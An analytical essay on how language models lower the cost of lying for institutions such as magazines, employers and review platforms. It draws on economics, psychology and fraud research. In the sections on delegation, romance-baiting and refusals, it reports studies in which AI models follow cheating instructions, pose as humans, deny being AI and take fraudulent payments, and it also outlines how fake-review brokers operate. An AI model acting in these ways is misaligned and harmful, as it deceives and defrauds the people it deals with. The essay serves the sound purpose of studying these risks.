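# Social institutions that rely on lying being costly

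## How the effort of lying protects institutions

Many institutions accept claims that they have no practical way of checking. Employers read cover letters, insurers read accounts of burglaries, and travel websites publish reviews by people who may never have visited the hotel. Most such claims are honest, partly because people are generally honest and partly because it is hard to lie convincingly. A liar has to spend time and money, produce evidence, sometimes recruit accomplices, keep the story consistent and put up with the discomfort of lying. Together, these burdens make up the cost of lying. Where that cost is high, an institution can manage with little verification. Language models, which are AI systems that generate text, have lowered some of these costs sharply and others hardly at all.

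The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* faced the change early. Neil Clarke started the magazine in October 2006, and it had published 241 issues by its twentieth anniversary, according to *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (Liptak, 2026). Anyone can submit a story, and the magazine pays 12 cents a word. It receives about 1,100 stories in a typical month, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023). On February 20, 2023, Clarke stopped taking submissions. By noon that day, the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, Clarke said in NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

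In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) described the magazine's earlier plagiarists, who put their own names on other people's stories or ran the stories through rewriting software that left clumsy sentences. One submission from 2021 was a garbled copy of a story from 1956. Such cases were rare and easy to spot. According to Fast Company Middle East (2023), Clarke banned fewer than 25 people a month before October 2022, then 50 in December, just after the chatbot ChatGPT came out, and almost 120 in January. Before ChatGPT, the work of writing several thousand words had kept most insincere people away, and the editors seldom had to ask who wrote a story. This is an example of screening by effort, which means sorting sincere or able people from others by asking for something that takes work, without checking the claim itself.

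Clarke reopened the magazine in March 2023. His own software now diverts suspicious stories into a separate queue, and he reads everything in it himself. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 submissions for 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That was roughly 130 more a month than the year before, and the number of stories he suspected without being certain grew by about the same amount. The system has kept working through surges worse than the one that closed the magazine, but Clarke says it has added substantially to his own workload.

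In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders treat *Clarkesworld* as one example of a general problem. They argue that older systems relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit volume, and that recipients cannot keep up once that difficulty is gone. They name newspapers, academic journals, legislatures, courts and employers among those affected. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists fifty kinds of interaction that now take almost no effort, from cold emails and patent applications to insurance claims and fake whistleblower reports. He grades the evidence and flags figures that come from interested parties. One entry is about a California cybersecurity firm that cut the time it took to draft a sales email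 from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

Both works are mainly about volume rather than honesty. A request for government records can be entirely truthful and still help overwhelm the office that must answer it. Looking at the decision a liar faces helps show what happens to honesty when writing takes little effort.

### When a lie pays

Suppose that a false claim brings the liar a gain *b* if it succeeds. The institution catches a share *p* of such claims, its detection rate, and imposes a penalty *F* on the liars it catches. Preparing the claim costs *c*, which the liar pays either way. On average the lie pays when

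(1 − *p*)*b* − *c* − *pF* > 0

Suppose a false claim is worth $60, the detection rate is 10% and the penalty is $100. The liar collects $60 nine times in ten and pays $100 one time in ten, so the lie is worth an average of $54 minus $10, or $44, before costs. If it takes $50 of time and materials to prepare, the liar loses $6 on average and has no reason to try. If a language model cuts that cost to 50 cents, the liar gains $43.50 on average, even though the institution is just as careful as before and the penalty is the same.

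With the same numbers, if a lie costs $50 to tell, the institution can deter lying by catching a little over 6% of false claims. If the cost falls to 50 cents, it has to catch about 37%. If it can still catch only 10%, it has to raise the penalty from $100 to more than $535.

In practice *p* depends on *c*, because institutions catch careless lies more often than careful ones. If the institution catches three in ten careless claims, a careless lie is worth only $12 before costs, compared with $44 for a careful one. A liar who wanted to save effort therefore had to accept more risk. A language model weakens that trade-off because it can produce fluent, consistent text as easily as clumsy text, which lowers both *p* and *c*.

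How far *p* falls is an empirical question, and it did not clearly fall at *Clarkesworld* in 2023. Clarke found the machine-written stories very poor and easy to reject, but he expected the tools to improve. He also had no doubt that some machine-written stories had already slipped past him or benefited from his caution. Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or software will be able to tell human from machine writing for long. Clarke has since had to revise his filters regularly, and he reports that submissions have shifted from wholly generated stories to partly generated ones, which are harder to identify with certainty.

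The magazine's case also shows why people attempt lies that almost never work. *Clarkesworld* takes stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words (Willison, 2023), so an acceptance is worth between $120 and $2,640. Only 1.21% of the submissions in the 2025 count reached the second round of reading. But someone who spends ten cents generating a story needs only a 1 in 1,200 chance of earning $120 to break even, if a ban does them no harm, and a ban does very little harm to a person who never meant to write. Many senders probably misjudged even those odds, since Clarke traced the surge to online promoters of quick money who circulated lists of paying magazines. Other editors told him of the same problem. It appeared to be worst at magazines with high rates and permanently open submissions, which is roughly what we would expect from a larger *b*.

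The penalty *F* can also shrink. A ban applies to a name, so a liar with several names can switch to another. Computer scientists call one actor's use of several invented or borrowed identities a Sybil attack. These false identities also do damage wherever an institution counts people. Schneier and Sanders give the example of lobbyists who write many letters and present each as the opinion of a separate citizen. Any single letter might express a reasonable view, but the lobbyists are lying about how many people hold it.

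This model is crude. It assumes that liars are calculating, although many people turn down lies that would benefit them, and experiments suggest that the discomfort of lying, which is part of *c*, is real. It also leaves out burdens on anyone but the liar, such as the time the editor spends reading 500 worthless stories.

### Signals and who can afford them

The inequality describes the liar's position, but economists have more often started with honest people who need to be believed. They define a signal as an observable act that tells others something hidden about the sender because it would take too much effort or money to fake. *Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), gives the standard account, which is set in hiring. Such models start from the premise that employers cannot see ability when they hire, or even for some time afterwards (Spence, 1981, *Signaling,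 Screening, and Information*), so they go by imperfect indicators such as education.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Spence shared, sets out the argument. Able workers are worth a higher wage to an employer than less able workers. To isolate the signal, Spence assumes that education teaches nothing useful. Education costs effort, time and money, but it costs able people less. Employers offer the high wage to everyone who has reached a certain level of education and the low wage to everyone else. If reaching that level costs less able workers more than the difference between the wages, and costs able workers less than the difference, only the able workers reach it. Employers then find that educated applicants are the able ones, as they expected, so they have reason to keep making the same offers. *Making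 Talk Cheap* (2025), a recent model of hiring, keeps the central assumption that abler workers can produce the same signal at lower cost.

A signal can also work when it costs everyone the same. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, distinguish between cases where people differ in what a signal costs them and cases where they differ in what they gain from it. A carefully researched letter to one company might take any applicant $40 worth of time. An applicant who really wants to work there expects $60 of benefit from sending it, while one who is writing to every company expects $15. Only the keen applicant writes, so the letter is evidence of interest. If the letter cost 50 cents, both would write, and the company would learn nothing about their interest.

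When people differ in their costs, the effect of AI depends on whose costs it lowers. Suppose a piece of work costs an able person $40 and an unable one $80. Any reward between those two figures attracts only the able. If AI halves both costs, to $20 and $40, only rewards between $20 and $40 still separate the two groups. At $60, a reward that used to attract only the able, everyone would now do the work. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the general point that a signal that survives a fall in everyone's costs can support only smaller benefits than before. An employer could also restore the old gap by demanding twice as much work. If AI instead lowers only the unable person's cost, to $40, no reward separates the two groups, and asking for more of the same work does not help.

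It is not settled which of these describes a given kind of work. *AI and the Market for Signals (2026)* models workers who can produce output by their own effort or buy it from an AI system. The model always has an equilibrium in which workers of different ability remain distinguishable, and AI pushes the most able to work harder. This counters the idea that cheap text must destroy every signal. But the model assumes that more able workers produce more with the same effort, and for a short form letter that advantage may be close to zero.

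When a signal fails, honest people suffer along with the institution. Spence's model has another equilibrium in which employers expect education to mean nothing and pay everyone the average wage, so nobody studies. That wage may be too low to keep good applicants. If half are worth $60 an hour and half $20, an employer who cannot tell them apart offers $40, and an able person who can earn $50 elsewhere leaves. The employer then faces a worse pool and offers less. George Akerlof first described this unraveling in the used-car market, where buyers who cannot recognize a good car will not pay enough for its owner to sell.

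### Proving what one knows

Some acts persuade because of what they require a person to know. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call any observable act that certifies a hidden fact about a mind a "mental proof", and hold that such proofs rest on signaling, proof of knowledge, or both. Proof of knowledge comes from cryptography, where Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues formalized it in the 1980s. A prover wants to convince a verifier that he or she has some knowledge or ability. In a good procedure, a sincere prover can always convince the verifier, and an insincere one can do so only with a probability that the verifier can make as small as desired.

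Asking several questions is one way to reduce the chance that someone without the knowledge will pass by guessing. If they have an even chance of guessing each answer, they have about one chance in a thousand of getting ten independent questions right. Keeping the questions hidden until the test also helps. Examinations and technical interviews work on this principle, using a few well-chosen problems to test for a much larger body of knowledge.

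Questioning can fail as a safeguard when the person answering is not the source of the answers. An applicant with a capable language model can answer questions on a subject he or she has never studied, and further questions help little because the model can answer those too. The examiner therefore has to make sure the applicant is working alone. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants moved its exams back to test centers from March 2026, where centers were available, citing concerns about the security of remote exams. *AI and the Market for Signals* treats the move as a response to this problem.

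An apology uses both kinds of proof. To apologize well, a person has to understand what went wrong and why it hurt, which shows knowledge, and spend time thinking about it, which shows that the relationship is worth the time. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Light use, such as correcting spelling and grammar, carried no penalty, so people evidently objected to AI replacing the writer's thinking rather than to any use of AI.

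### Honest help, floods and deception

Much of the public argument about AI-written text confuses getting help with writing and lying. A job applicant who asks a language model to improve the English in a truthful résumé deceives nobody. Schneier and Sanders see no problem with it, and point out that wealthy people have long paid for such help, as have many scientists whose first language is not English. They object to lying about identity or experience, or cheating in an interview.

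A flood of poor material is a different problem from deception. Stanford University Libraries' *AI Slop* quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who reserves the word "slop" for content that someone has "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it" and says that not everything AI generates is slop. Slop uses up readers' time even if nothing in it is false. Deception requires a false claim that somebody is meant to believe, and even a very small amount can do great harm, as when one forged reference gets an unqualified person a job.

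The *Clarkesworld* submissions overwhelmed the people reading them, and their senders passed off generated work as their own. The magazine now makes every author declare that no AI tool created or assisted with the story, so anyone who submits a generated story has to lie explicitly. If the magazine accepted AI-written fiction, the same story would add to the volume without deceiving anyone. A cap on the number of submissions can control the volume but still let a careful liar through.

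Screening by effort also burdened honest people. A $50 barrier stops the liar in the earlier example, but it also stops anyone with a truthful claim worth $40. People with little time, little money or weak written English are the most likely to give up. Clarke worried from the start that new defenses would shut out new and international authors, and he rejected submission fees because, as Black Gate quotes him, they would sacrifice too many legitimate writers. Lower effort therefore lets in people whom institutions should already have been hearing from.

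Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a student in a developing country, without a recognized school or useful contacts, who could once win a professor's attention with a thoughtful email. The student can now write a better email, but so can everyone else, so the professor has less reason to read it. A student at a famous university has other ways to be believed. I expect easier writing to help people most where the institution can judge the claim itself, and to hurt them where the writing was their only evidence. Signaling is also wasteful. In Spence's model, people pay for an education that teaches them nothing, and whether they are better off when the signal stops working depends on what replaces it.

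AI's effect on an institution therefore depends largely on which difficulties stopped liars there, how much AI has reduced them, and what other protection remains. A fake hotel review took ten minutes of typing, while a large insurance fraud might have needed a damaged car and a cooperative mechanic. AI can write the mechanic's letter, but it cannot by itself supply a mechanic who will confirm the letter over the telephone. The remaining protection might be a reputation the liar would hate to lose, a record that someone can check, or a court that punishes perjury.

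## What lying costs people, and what AI changes

Researchers have measured some parts of the cost of lying, *c*, much better than others, and AI does not lower them all equally.

### Mental effort

A liar has to invent a story while remembering the true one, avoid contradicting what the listener already knows, and watch for signs of disbelief. Psychologists measure this effort by timing people. In a typical experiment, participants answer simple questions on a computer as fast as they can, truthfully on some trials and falsely on others. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 such studies with a total of 3,307 participants. Lies took about one standard deviation longer (*d* = 1.049), a large effect, even after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. None of the studies found that people lied significantly faster than they told the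 truth.

In an experiment reported in *When deception becomes easy* (2015), people took 1.41 seconds on average to answer truthfully and 1.58 to lie. The difference is too small to deter anyone, but it is a sign of extra mental work, which grows when the liar has more to decide. In *Telling Lies* (2013), Williams, Bott and colleagues asked people to name the color of a square or lie about it. Lying added more time when people had several false answers to choose from than when they had only one. It added less time when people chose for themselves whether to lie, so experiments that order people to lie may overstate the effort of lying voluntarily.

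The delay is also easy to hide. In 17 studies whose participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, the effect was close to zero (*d* = 0.128). Two earlier reviews of interview experiments found effects of 0.02 and 0.13, and a third, summarized in *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (2012), found 0.177. Suchotzki and colleagues note that researchers in interview studies often used stopwatches and took few measurements, so they may have missed a real difference. An interviewer has the same problem and cannot expect to recognize a liar by a pause. Observers catch more liars when the interviewer makes answering harder, by asking unexpected questions or having people tell their story backwards.

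Most institutions that rely on written claims never apply that kind of pressure. Someone inventing a burglary for an insurer can spend all evening on the story, so a language model mainly saves them time. The mental effort of lying matters more in a live exchange, unless the liar can secretly consult a model.

### Conscience

Many people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them. Economists study this by asking people to roll a die in private and report the number. They pay more for higher reports. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5, so a higher average shows how much lying took place.

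*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this general kind and found that participants gave up, on average, about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each point on the die paid a dollar, honest people would collect $3.50 on average, and people who cared only about money would all report a six and collect $6. Participants who gave up three-quarters of that $2.50 difference would collect about $4.13. The pattern held even when the stakes were 500 times higher. From further experiments, Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

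The strength of this restraint seems to depend on the situation. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments that used four kinds of task. Dishonesty varied with the size of the reward and the effects on other people, and people lied more in laboratory studies than in field studies. The last finding suggests that laboratory studies do not exaggerate people's honesty, which is reassuring for institutions.

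But even if conscience stops most people from lying, an institution can still receive many false claims, because AI increases how many each person who does lie can send. If 95 people in 100 would never write a fake review, the other five can still write thousands with a language model.

### Handing the lie to someone else

People also feel less responsible for a lie they did not tell themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls at a cent per point. Some reported the rolls themselves and the rest instructed a machine to do it. How often people chose honesty depended heavily on how they gave the instruction:

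| How participants reported their rolls | Share choosing honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same as in the first experiment.

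Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit the instruction has to be. Someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to state the lie. Some participants may have taken the dial as permission, but the result held when the researchers changed the wording at the dial's two ends. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so delegation seems to weaken conscience a little even when the instruction is plain. The stakes were only a few cents, so it is hard to say how people would behave with a tax refund or an insurance payment.

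People usually instruct language models in ordinary words, as they would an assistant. When 390 people wrote such instructions, about a quarter described their own as asking for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a follow-up experiment, participants earned money and then had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%.

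The agents' responses differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so those rates are weak evidence of how current systems behave. The human figures should stay relevant for longer. They suggest that a person who needed someone else's help to lie often failed to get it, an obstacle that AI can remove.

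### Accomplices who talk

An accomplice who agrees to help can still give the secret away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled this risk to show why huge scientific hoaxes are implausible. Grimes assumes that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If *N* people know, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

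*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed. The lowest estimate came from the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about it and that the chance of exposure by then was one half. That makes *p* about four in a million per person per year. At this rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, and about 1,250 could keep it for ten years with the same risk.

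Institutions mostly face much smaller groups. For ten people over five years, the same formula gives a 0.02% chance of exposure. Grimes's highest estimate of *p*, from a scandal in the FBI's forensic laboratory, is about 60 times larger but raises the chance only to 1.2%. If these rates applied to everyday fraud, the risk of a leak would hardly deter anyone.

Grimes's figures probably do not apply. Most of the 30,000 staff cannot have known about the program, which makes *p* too low. But Grimes could use only secrets that came out, which may make it too high. Grimes acknowledges both problems. The philosopher Charles Pigden's work suggests another objection, that no fixed rate can be right. As *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) explains, Pigden argues that we should expect people to defect when they have little to lose and much to gain. A mechanic who helped stage a car accident might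 escape prosecution by confessing, while an intelligence officer who leaks may go to prison. The chance that the mechanic talks could be far higher than four in a million.

The original formula also has a mathematical flaw. As conspirators die, its total probability of exposure eventually falls, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes's later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) avoids this by adding up the risk over time. The flaw does not affect the figures above, which assume a constant number of people.

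A fraudster who wanted fifty apparently independent supporters used to have to recruit fifty people or write all fifty parts himself. With AI agents, which are language models that take actions over many steps, one person can run all fifty false identities. In Grimes's terms, *N* is then one. The fraudster has nobody to recruit or pay, and no accomplice who might quarrel over the money or confess in return for leniency. However, the company that hosts the model may keep records of the conversations, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

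### Keeping a false identity going

Sustained deception takes memory, because each new message can contradict an earlier one. Language models also have trouble staying consistent. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned fictional characters to seven models and tested them over conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually slipped back toward their default behavior, and did so faster when working on users' tasks than when answering questions about the character. Earlier experiments, summarized in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), had found significant drift within eight rounds in an older model.

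This protection is weaker than it looks. The characters included a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, while a fraudster usually wants a much more ordinary character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that additional training can help a model stay in character in longer conversations. Software can also repeat the character description to the model during the conversation.

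*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used such reminders. It was modeled on romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone befriends a victim by text message for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. The researchers asked 22 volunteers to chat with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Each day, the agent's software gave the model its backstory, summaries of the previous days and the latest messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI agent more.

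The agent forgot one volunteer's name and on another occasion introduced itself again, but people accepted its apology for being forgetful. Real acquaintances forget things too, so a contradiction is weak evidence of a lie unless someone follows it up.

The experiment was small and artificial. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training rather than practiced fraudsters, the two partners recommended different apps, and the volunteers had agreed to keep talking. Many real frauds also last much longer than a week. The experiment still shows that an AI agent can keep up a false identity for days with people who do not suspect it. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it is also much easier to pick the AI from two familiar partners than to judge whether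 a single partner is one.

Suspicion alone may not help much in a short exchange. In *RogueAI* (2026), members of the Italian public questioned two AI systems, knowing that one had instructions to deceive them. They identified the deceiver in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The deceptive system tended to give shorter, more hesitant and less helpful answers, but participants did not use these cues.

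Imitating a particular person to people who know them is harder than posing as an invented person, and the evidence is weaker. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested it on the researcher's friends and colleagues in text chats of up to ten minutes. The judges chose the system over a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the actual researcher over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. A fraudster would also need a similar archive of messages, which isn't necessary for posing as an invented person.

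Cost can still be an obstacle to automating long deceptions. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside romance-baiting operations, many of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust by text, work that looks easy to automate. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an operation that had automated the whole process. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. In short frauds, the conversation is already very cheap to automate.

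### When the model refuses

A liar who uses AI may face a new obstacle, because the model can decline to help. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models on a common marketplace fraud, in which a seller offers free furniture, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The instructions described the sales approach without calling it a scam and used no special technique to bypass the models' safeguards. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, with another copy of the same model as the buyer.

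The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment, and the fee was $35 or $70. One model always refused to play the seller, another broke off to warn the buyer in almost half of its conversations, and the other eight played the seller in nearly all of theirs.

Counting only outright refusals understates how often the models protected the buyer. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but in 88 conversations it agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which defeats the fraud. In 133 conversations, however, models took the money even after identifying a possible scam in their reasoning or messages. In some of these, the model reasoned that the seller was honest because it intended to deliver the furniture, even though the furniture did not exist.

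These figures measure how willing the models were to take part, and are weak evidence of how often real people would pay. The buyers were language models that were told to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. A real fraudster would also need a marketplace account that survives moderation and a way to receive the money.

Other safeguards did little against friendly deception. Gressel and colleagues told three models to pose as a person and then asked them, in several ways, whether they were AI. None disclosed that it was an AI in any trial. One automated filter flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams but correctly identified none of the romance-baiting conversations, which consist mostly of friendly messages until the scammer asks for money. Köbis and colleagues had more success with an explicit ban on misreporting, which worked best when they added it to the end of the user's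 own instructions. A company that offers tax software could add such a ban, but a liar who writes directly to a model has no reason to.

Refusals also have to be nearly universal to hinder a determined liar much, since a liar turned away by one model can try another. In Squire's experiment, the buyer's caution made a larger difference. Three kinds of buyer, including one who was uneasy about paying in advance, paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller played along. Buyers who wanted to know the seller's identity paid in only 21%. The most willing model gave such buyers an invented telephone number in 16 conversations, and they paid every time. The experiment confined both sides to the chat, so the buyers could not check the number by calling it.

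## Online reviews

A shopper who sees that 200 people liked a kettle can rely on their reviews without trusting any particular reviewer, because 200 unconnected buyers are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by accident. If a good hotel pleases 80% of its guests and a mediocre one pleases 50%, one guest's favorable review raises the odds that the hotel is good by a factor of 1.6, and ten from unconnected guests raise the odds by a factor of about 110. If the owner wrote all ten, they are not evidence that the hotel is good, because the owner of a mediocre hotel would have written the same ones.

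Someone who wants to fake agreement among reviewers has to look like many customers. Before AI, this took differently worded reviews, accounts with a believable history, purchases on sites that asked for them, and posting dates spread over days or weeks. The number of fake reviews needed depends on whether the goal is to raise or lower the rating. A café with 40 reviews averaging 4.2 stars needs 14 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.4, but a rival can bring the original average below 4.0 with three one-star reviews.

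### The market before AI

Sellers on Amazon used to pay real customers for reviews, which they arranged in private Facebook groups. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) sent research assistants into these groups and followed about 1,500 of the products on offer in 2019 and 2020. On a typical day in 2020, the study found about 23 such groups, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews each.

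A seller would post a photograph of the product, and an interested member would reply by private message. The seller then gave the member search terms instead of a link, so that the visit looked like ordinary shopping. The member bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. Only about 15% of products came with an extra commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers wanted reviewers who lived in the United States and had reviewed other products before. Amazon labeled these reviews "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer had in fact bought the product.

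Even then, most of the seller's expense was the product itself, and little of it was for the text. The reviewer wrote the text as part of the deal, often at length and with photographs.

The reviews worked for a while. Average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from roughly 16 units a week to 20. Sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews did not cause the whole increase in sales. But a temporary change in Amazon's policy let He and colleagues isolate the effect of manipulated ratings on sales, which they found was large.

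Once the sellers stopped paying, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, with the steepest rise for products new to the site. This is the best evidence here of harm to shoppers, since it suggests many buyers got something worse than the reviews had led them to expect. Some may have left one star partly to correct an inflated average, but that also means they felt misled.

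Researchers identified products whose sellers were buying reviews. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews for these products, compared with 23% for similar products whose sellers the researchers had not seen buying any. Half of the deletions came more than 53 days after posting, while half of the campaigns to recruit reviewers lasted six days or less, so a seller could make extra sales from the reviews before losing them.

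### What brokers sell now

Fake reviews are still sold despite repeated attempts to stop the trade. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) describes sellers who still offer free products or commissions for reviews through Facebook, and specialized websites that coordinate people or bots. Brokers have changed their methods as platforms have improved detection. Honest sellers who lose business to competitors with bought ratings are tempted to buy some too. Undercover investigators for the British consumer group Which? found brokers offering reviews for as little as £4 (*Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*).

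AI now does some of the work of producing fake reviews, as a recent case in Singapore shows. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), the country's competition regulator found that Julian Tung had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including funeral directors, hair studios and restaurants. Packages cost between 139 and 219 Singapore dollars. Tung used generative AI to vary the style, include local details and add small imperfections. A dashboard used each client's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews to produce new ones. Some of the new reviews began with a doubt that the supposed customer then overcame.

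But Tung still recruited people on the messaging service Telegram and paid them to post what the software had written. He also promised to replace reviews that platforms took down, up to 30% of the number a client had bought. A language model can write replacement text for almost nothing, but each replacement still needs an account to post it, and the cap suggests that Tung had a limited supply of accounts.

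Two other Singapore cases support that reading. CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* describes a car-detailing business that used ChatGPT to write reviews matching the work it had done for real customers, then posted them under those customers' names with pictures of their cars. It didn't need to recruit reviewers because the website accepted reviews through a QR code, without an account. The scheme failed when a customer found a review she had never written. In the other case, the electronics chain Gain City received one-star reviews with no text after strangers offered its staff a paid service for removing bad reviews, according to Mothership (2026). Posting those reviews required only accounts that could leave a star rating, so a language model would not have helped.

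### Reading for fakes

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether shoppers can still spot fake reviews when ChatGPT writes them. They first measured the length, slang, punctuation and spelling mistakes in thousands of Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then told a 2025 version of ChatGPT to imitate those habits, including about five mistakes for every ten reviews. They mixed 25 of its reviews with 25 written by people and asked 288 British adults to label each one as real or fake.

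The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They accepted 65.8% of the human reviews and 64.2% of the machine-written ones. If one review in ten on a website were fake, a shopper who judged as they did and ignored every review that seemed fake would cut the share of fakes among the reviews they read from 10% to about 9.8%. The participants' average confidence was 67%, and the more confident ones were no more accurate.

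In a second study, seven language models judged the same 50 reviews three times each. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. Most of them labeled nearly every review real, and together they recognized about 9% of the fakes. These models date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can detect. Current models can presumably also write better fakes.

Meng and colleagues then looked at which reviews had misled people. Participants distrusted positive reviews. The higher the rating, the more often they spotted a fake (*r* = 0.751), but the less often they recognized a human-written review as real (*r* = −0.721). Fake negative reviews were therefore the most likely to fool them, which is worrying because a few one-star reviews can damage a small business. However, the 25 fakes averaged 3.9 stars, so the finding about negative ones is based on only a handful of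 reviews.

The experiment also tested for authorship, not honesty. It would have counted a glowing review as real if a paid reviewer had written it without AI, and a truthful customer's review as fake if ChatGPT had written it. Even someone who could recognize AI-written text perfectly would miss the Facebook reviewers and wrongly accuse honest customers who used AI to help with their English.

Osborne concludes that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. These results suggest that this is because teaching people to read more carefully does not help much if the text contains no reliable sign that a review is fake.

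Platforms have more evidence than readers do about whether a review is fake. They can see when an account was opened, which device it uses, what else it has reviewed and whether twenty reviews of one plumber arrived on the same afternoon. Improving the writing in a review doesn't hide these patterns. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) explains that Trustpilot, a website where customers review businesses, uses software to look for unusual activity and coordinated behavior.

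### Counting removals

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million reviews it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Its automated systems caught more than 90% of the reviews it removed. The company removed 4.5 million in 2024, and in earlier years it removed about 6% of reviews, according to Lerman and colleagues.

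Google's totals are much larger but cover more kinds of abuse. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion. The 292 million broke various Google policies, so not all of them were fake. Google also restricted posting from more than 782,000 accounts and removed over 13 million fake business profiles.

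Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024 and 7.8 million in 2025. These totals don't show how fast faking has grown, because they depend on both the number of fakes submitted and the share detected, and Trustpilot publishes neither. The totals are consistent with either a fall or a rise in the number of fakes that got through. If fakers submitted 9 million reviews in each year, Trustpilot caught half in 2024 and 87% in 2025, and the number that got through fell from 4.5 million to 1.2 million. If Trustpilot instead caught half in both years, fakers submitted 15.6 million in 2025, and the number that got through rose to 7.8 million.

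The 90% figure is the share of *caught* fakes that software caught without human help, so it could be that high even if most fakes went undetected. Removals may also include honest reviews that looked suspicious. According to TechInformed, Trustpilot credited its improved systems for a 53% rise in automatic removals in 2024. When Trustpilot reported the 2025 increase, it warned that bad actors were using AI to work on a larger scale. Better detection or more fakes could explain the increase in either year.

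Estimating the detection rate requires a set of reviews already known to be fake. Sherry He and colleagues came close by identifying products whose sellers were openly recruiting fake reviewers. Investigators could also set up test businesses, buy reviews for them from brokers, and count how many were still posted a month later. Platforms could run such tests on themselves and publish the results, from which the public would learn far more than from the number of reviews removed.

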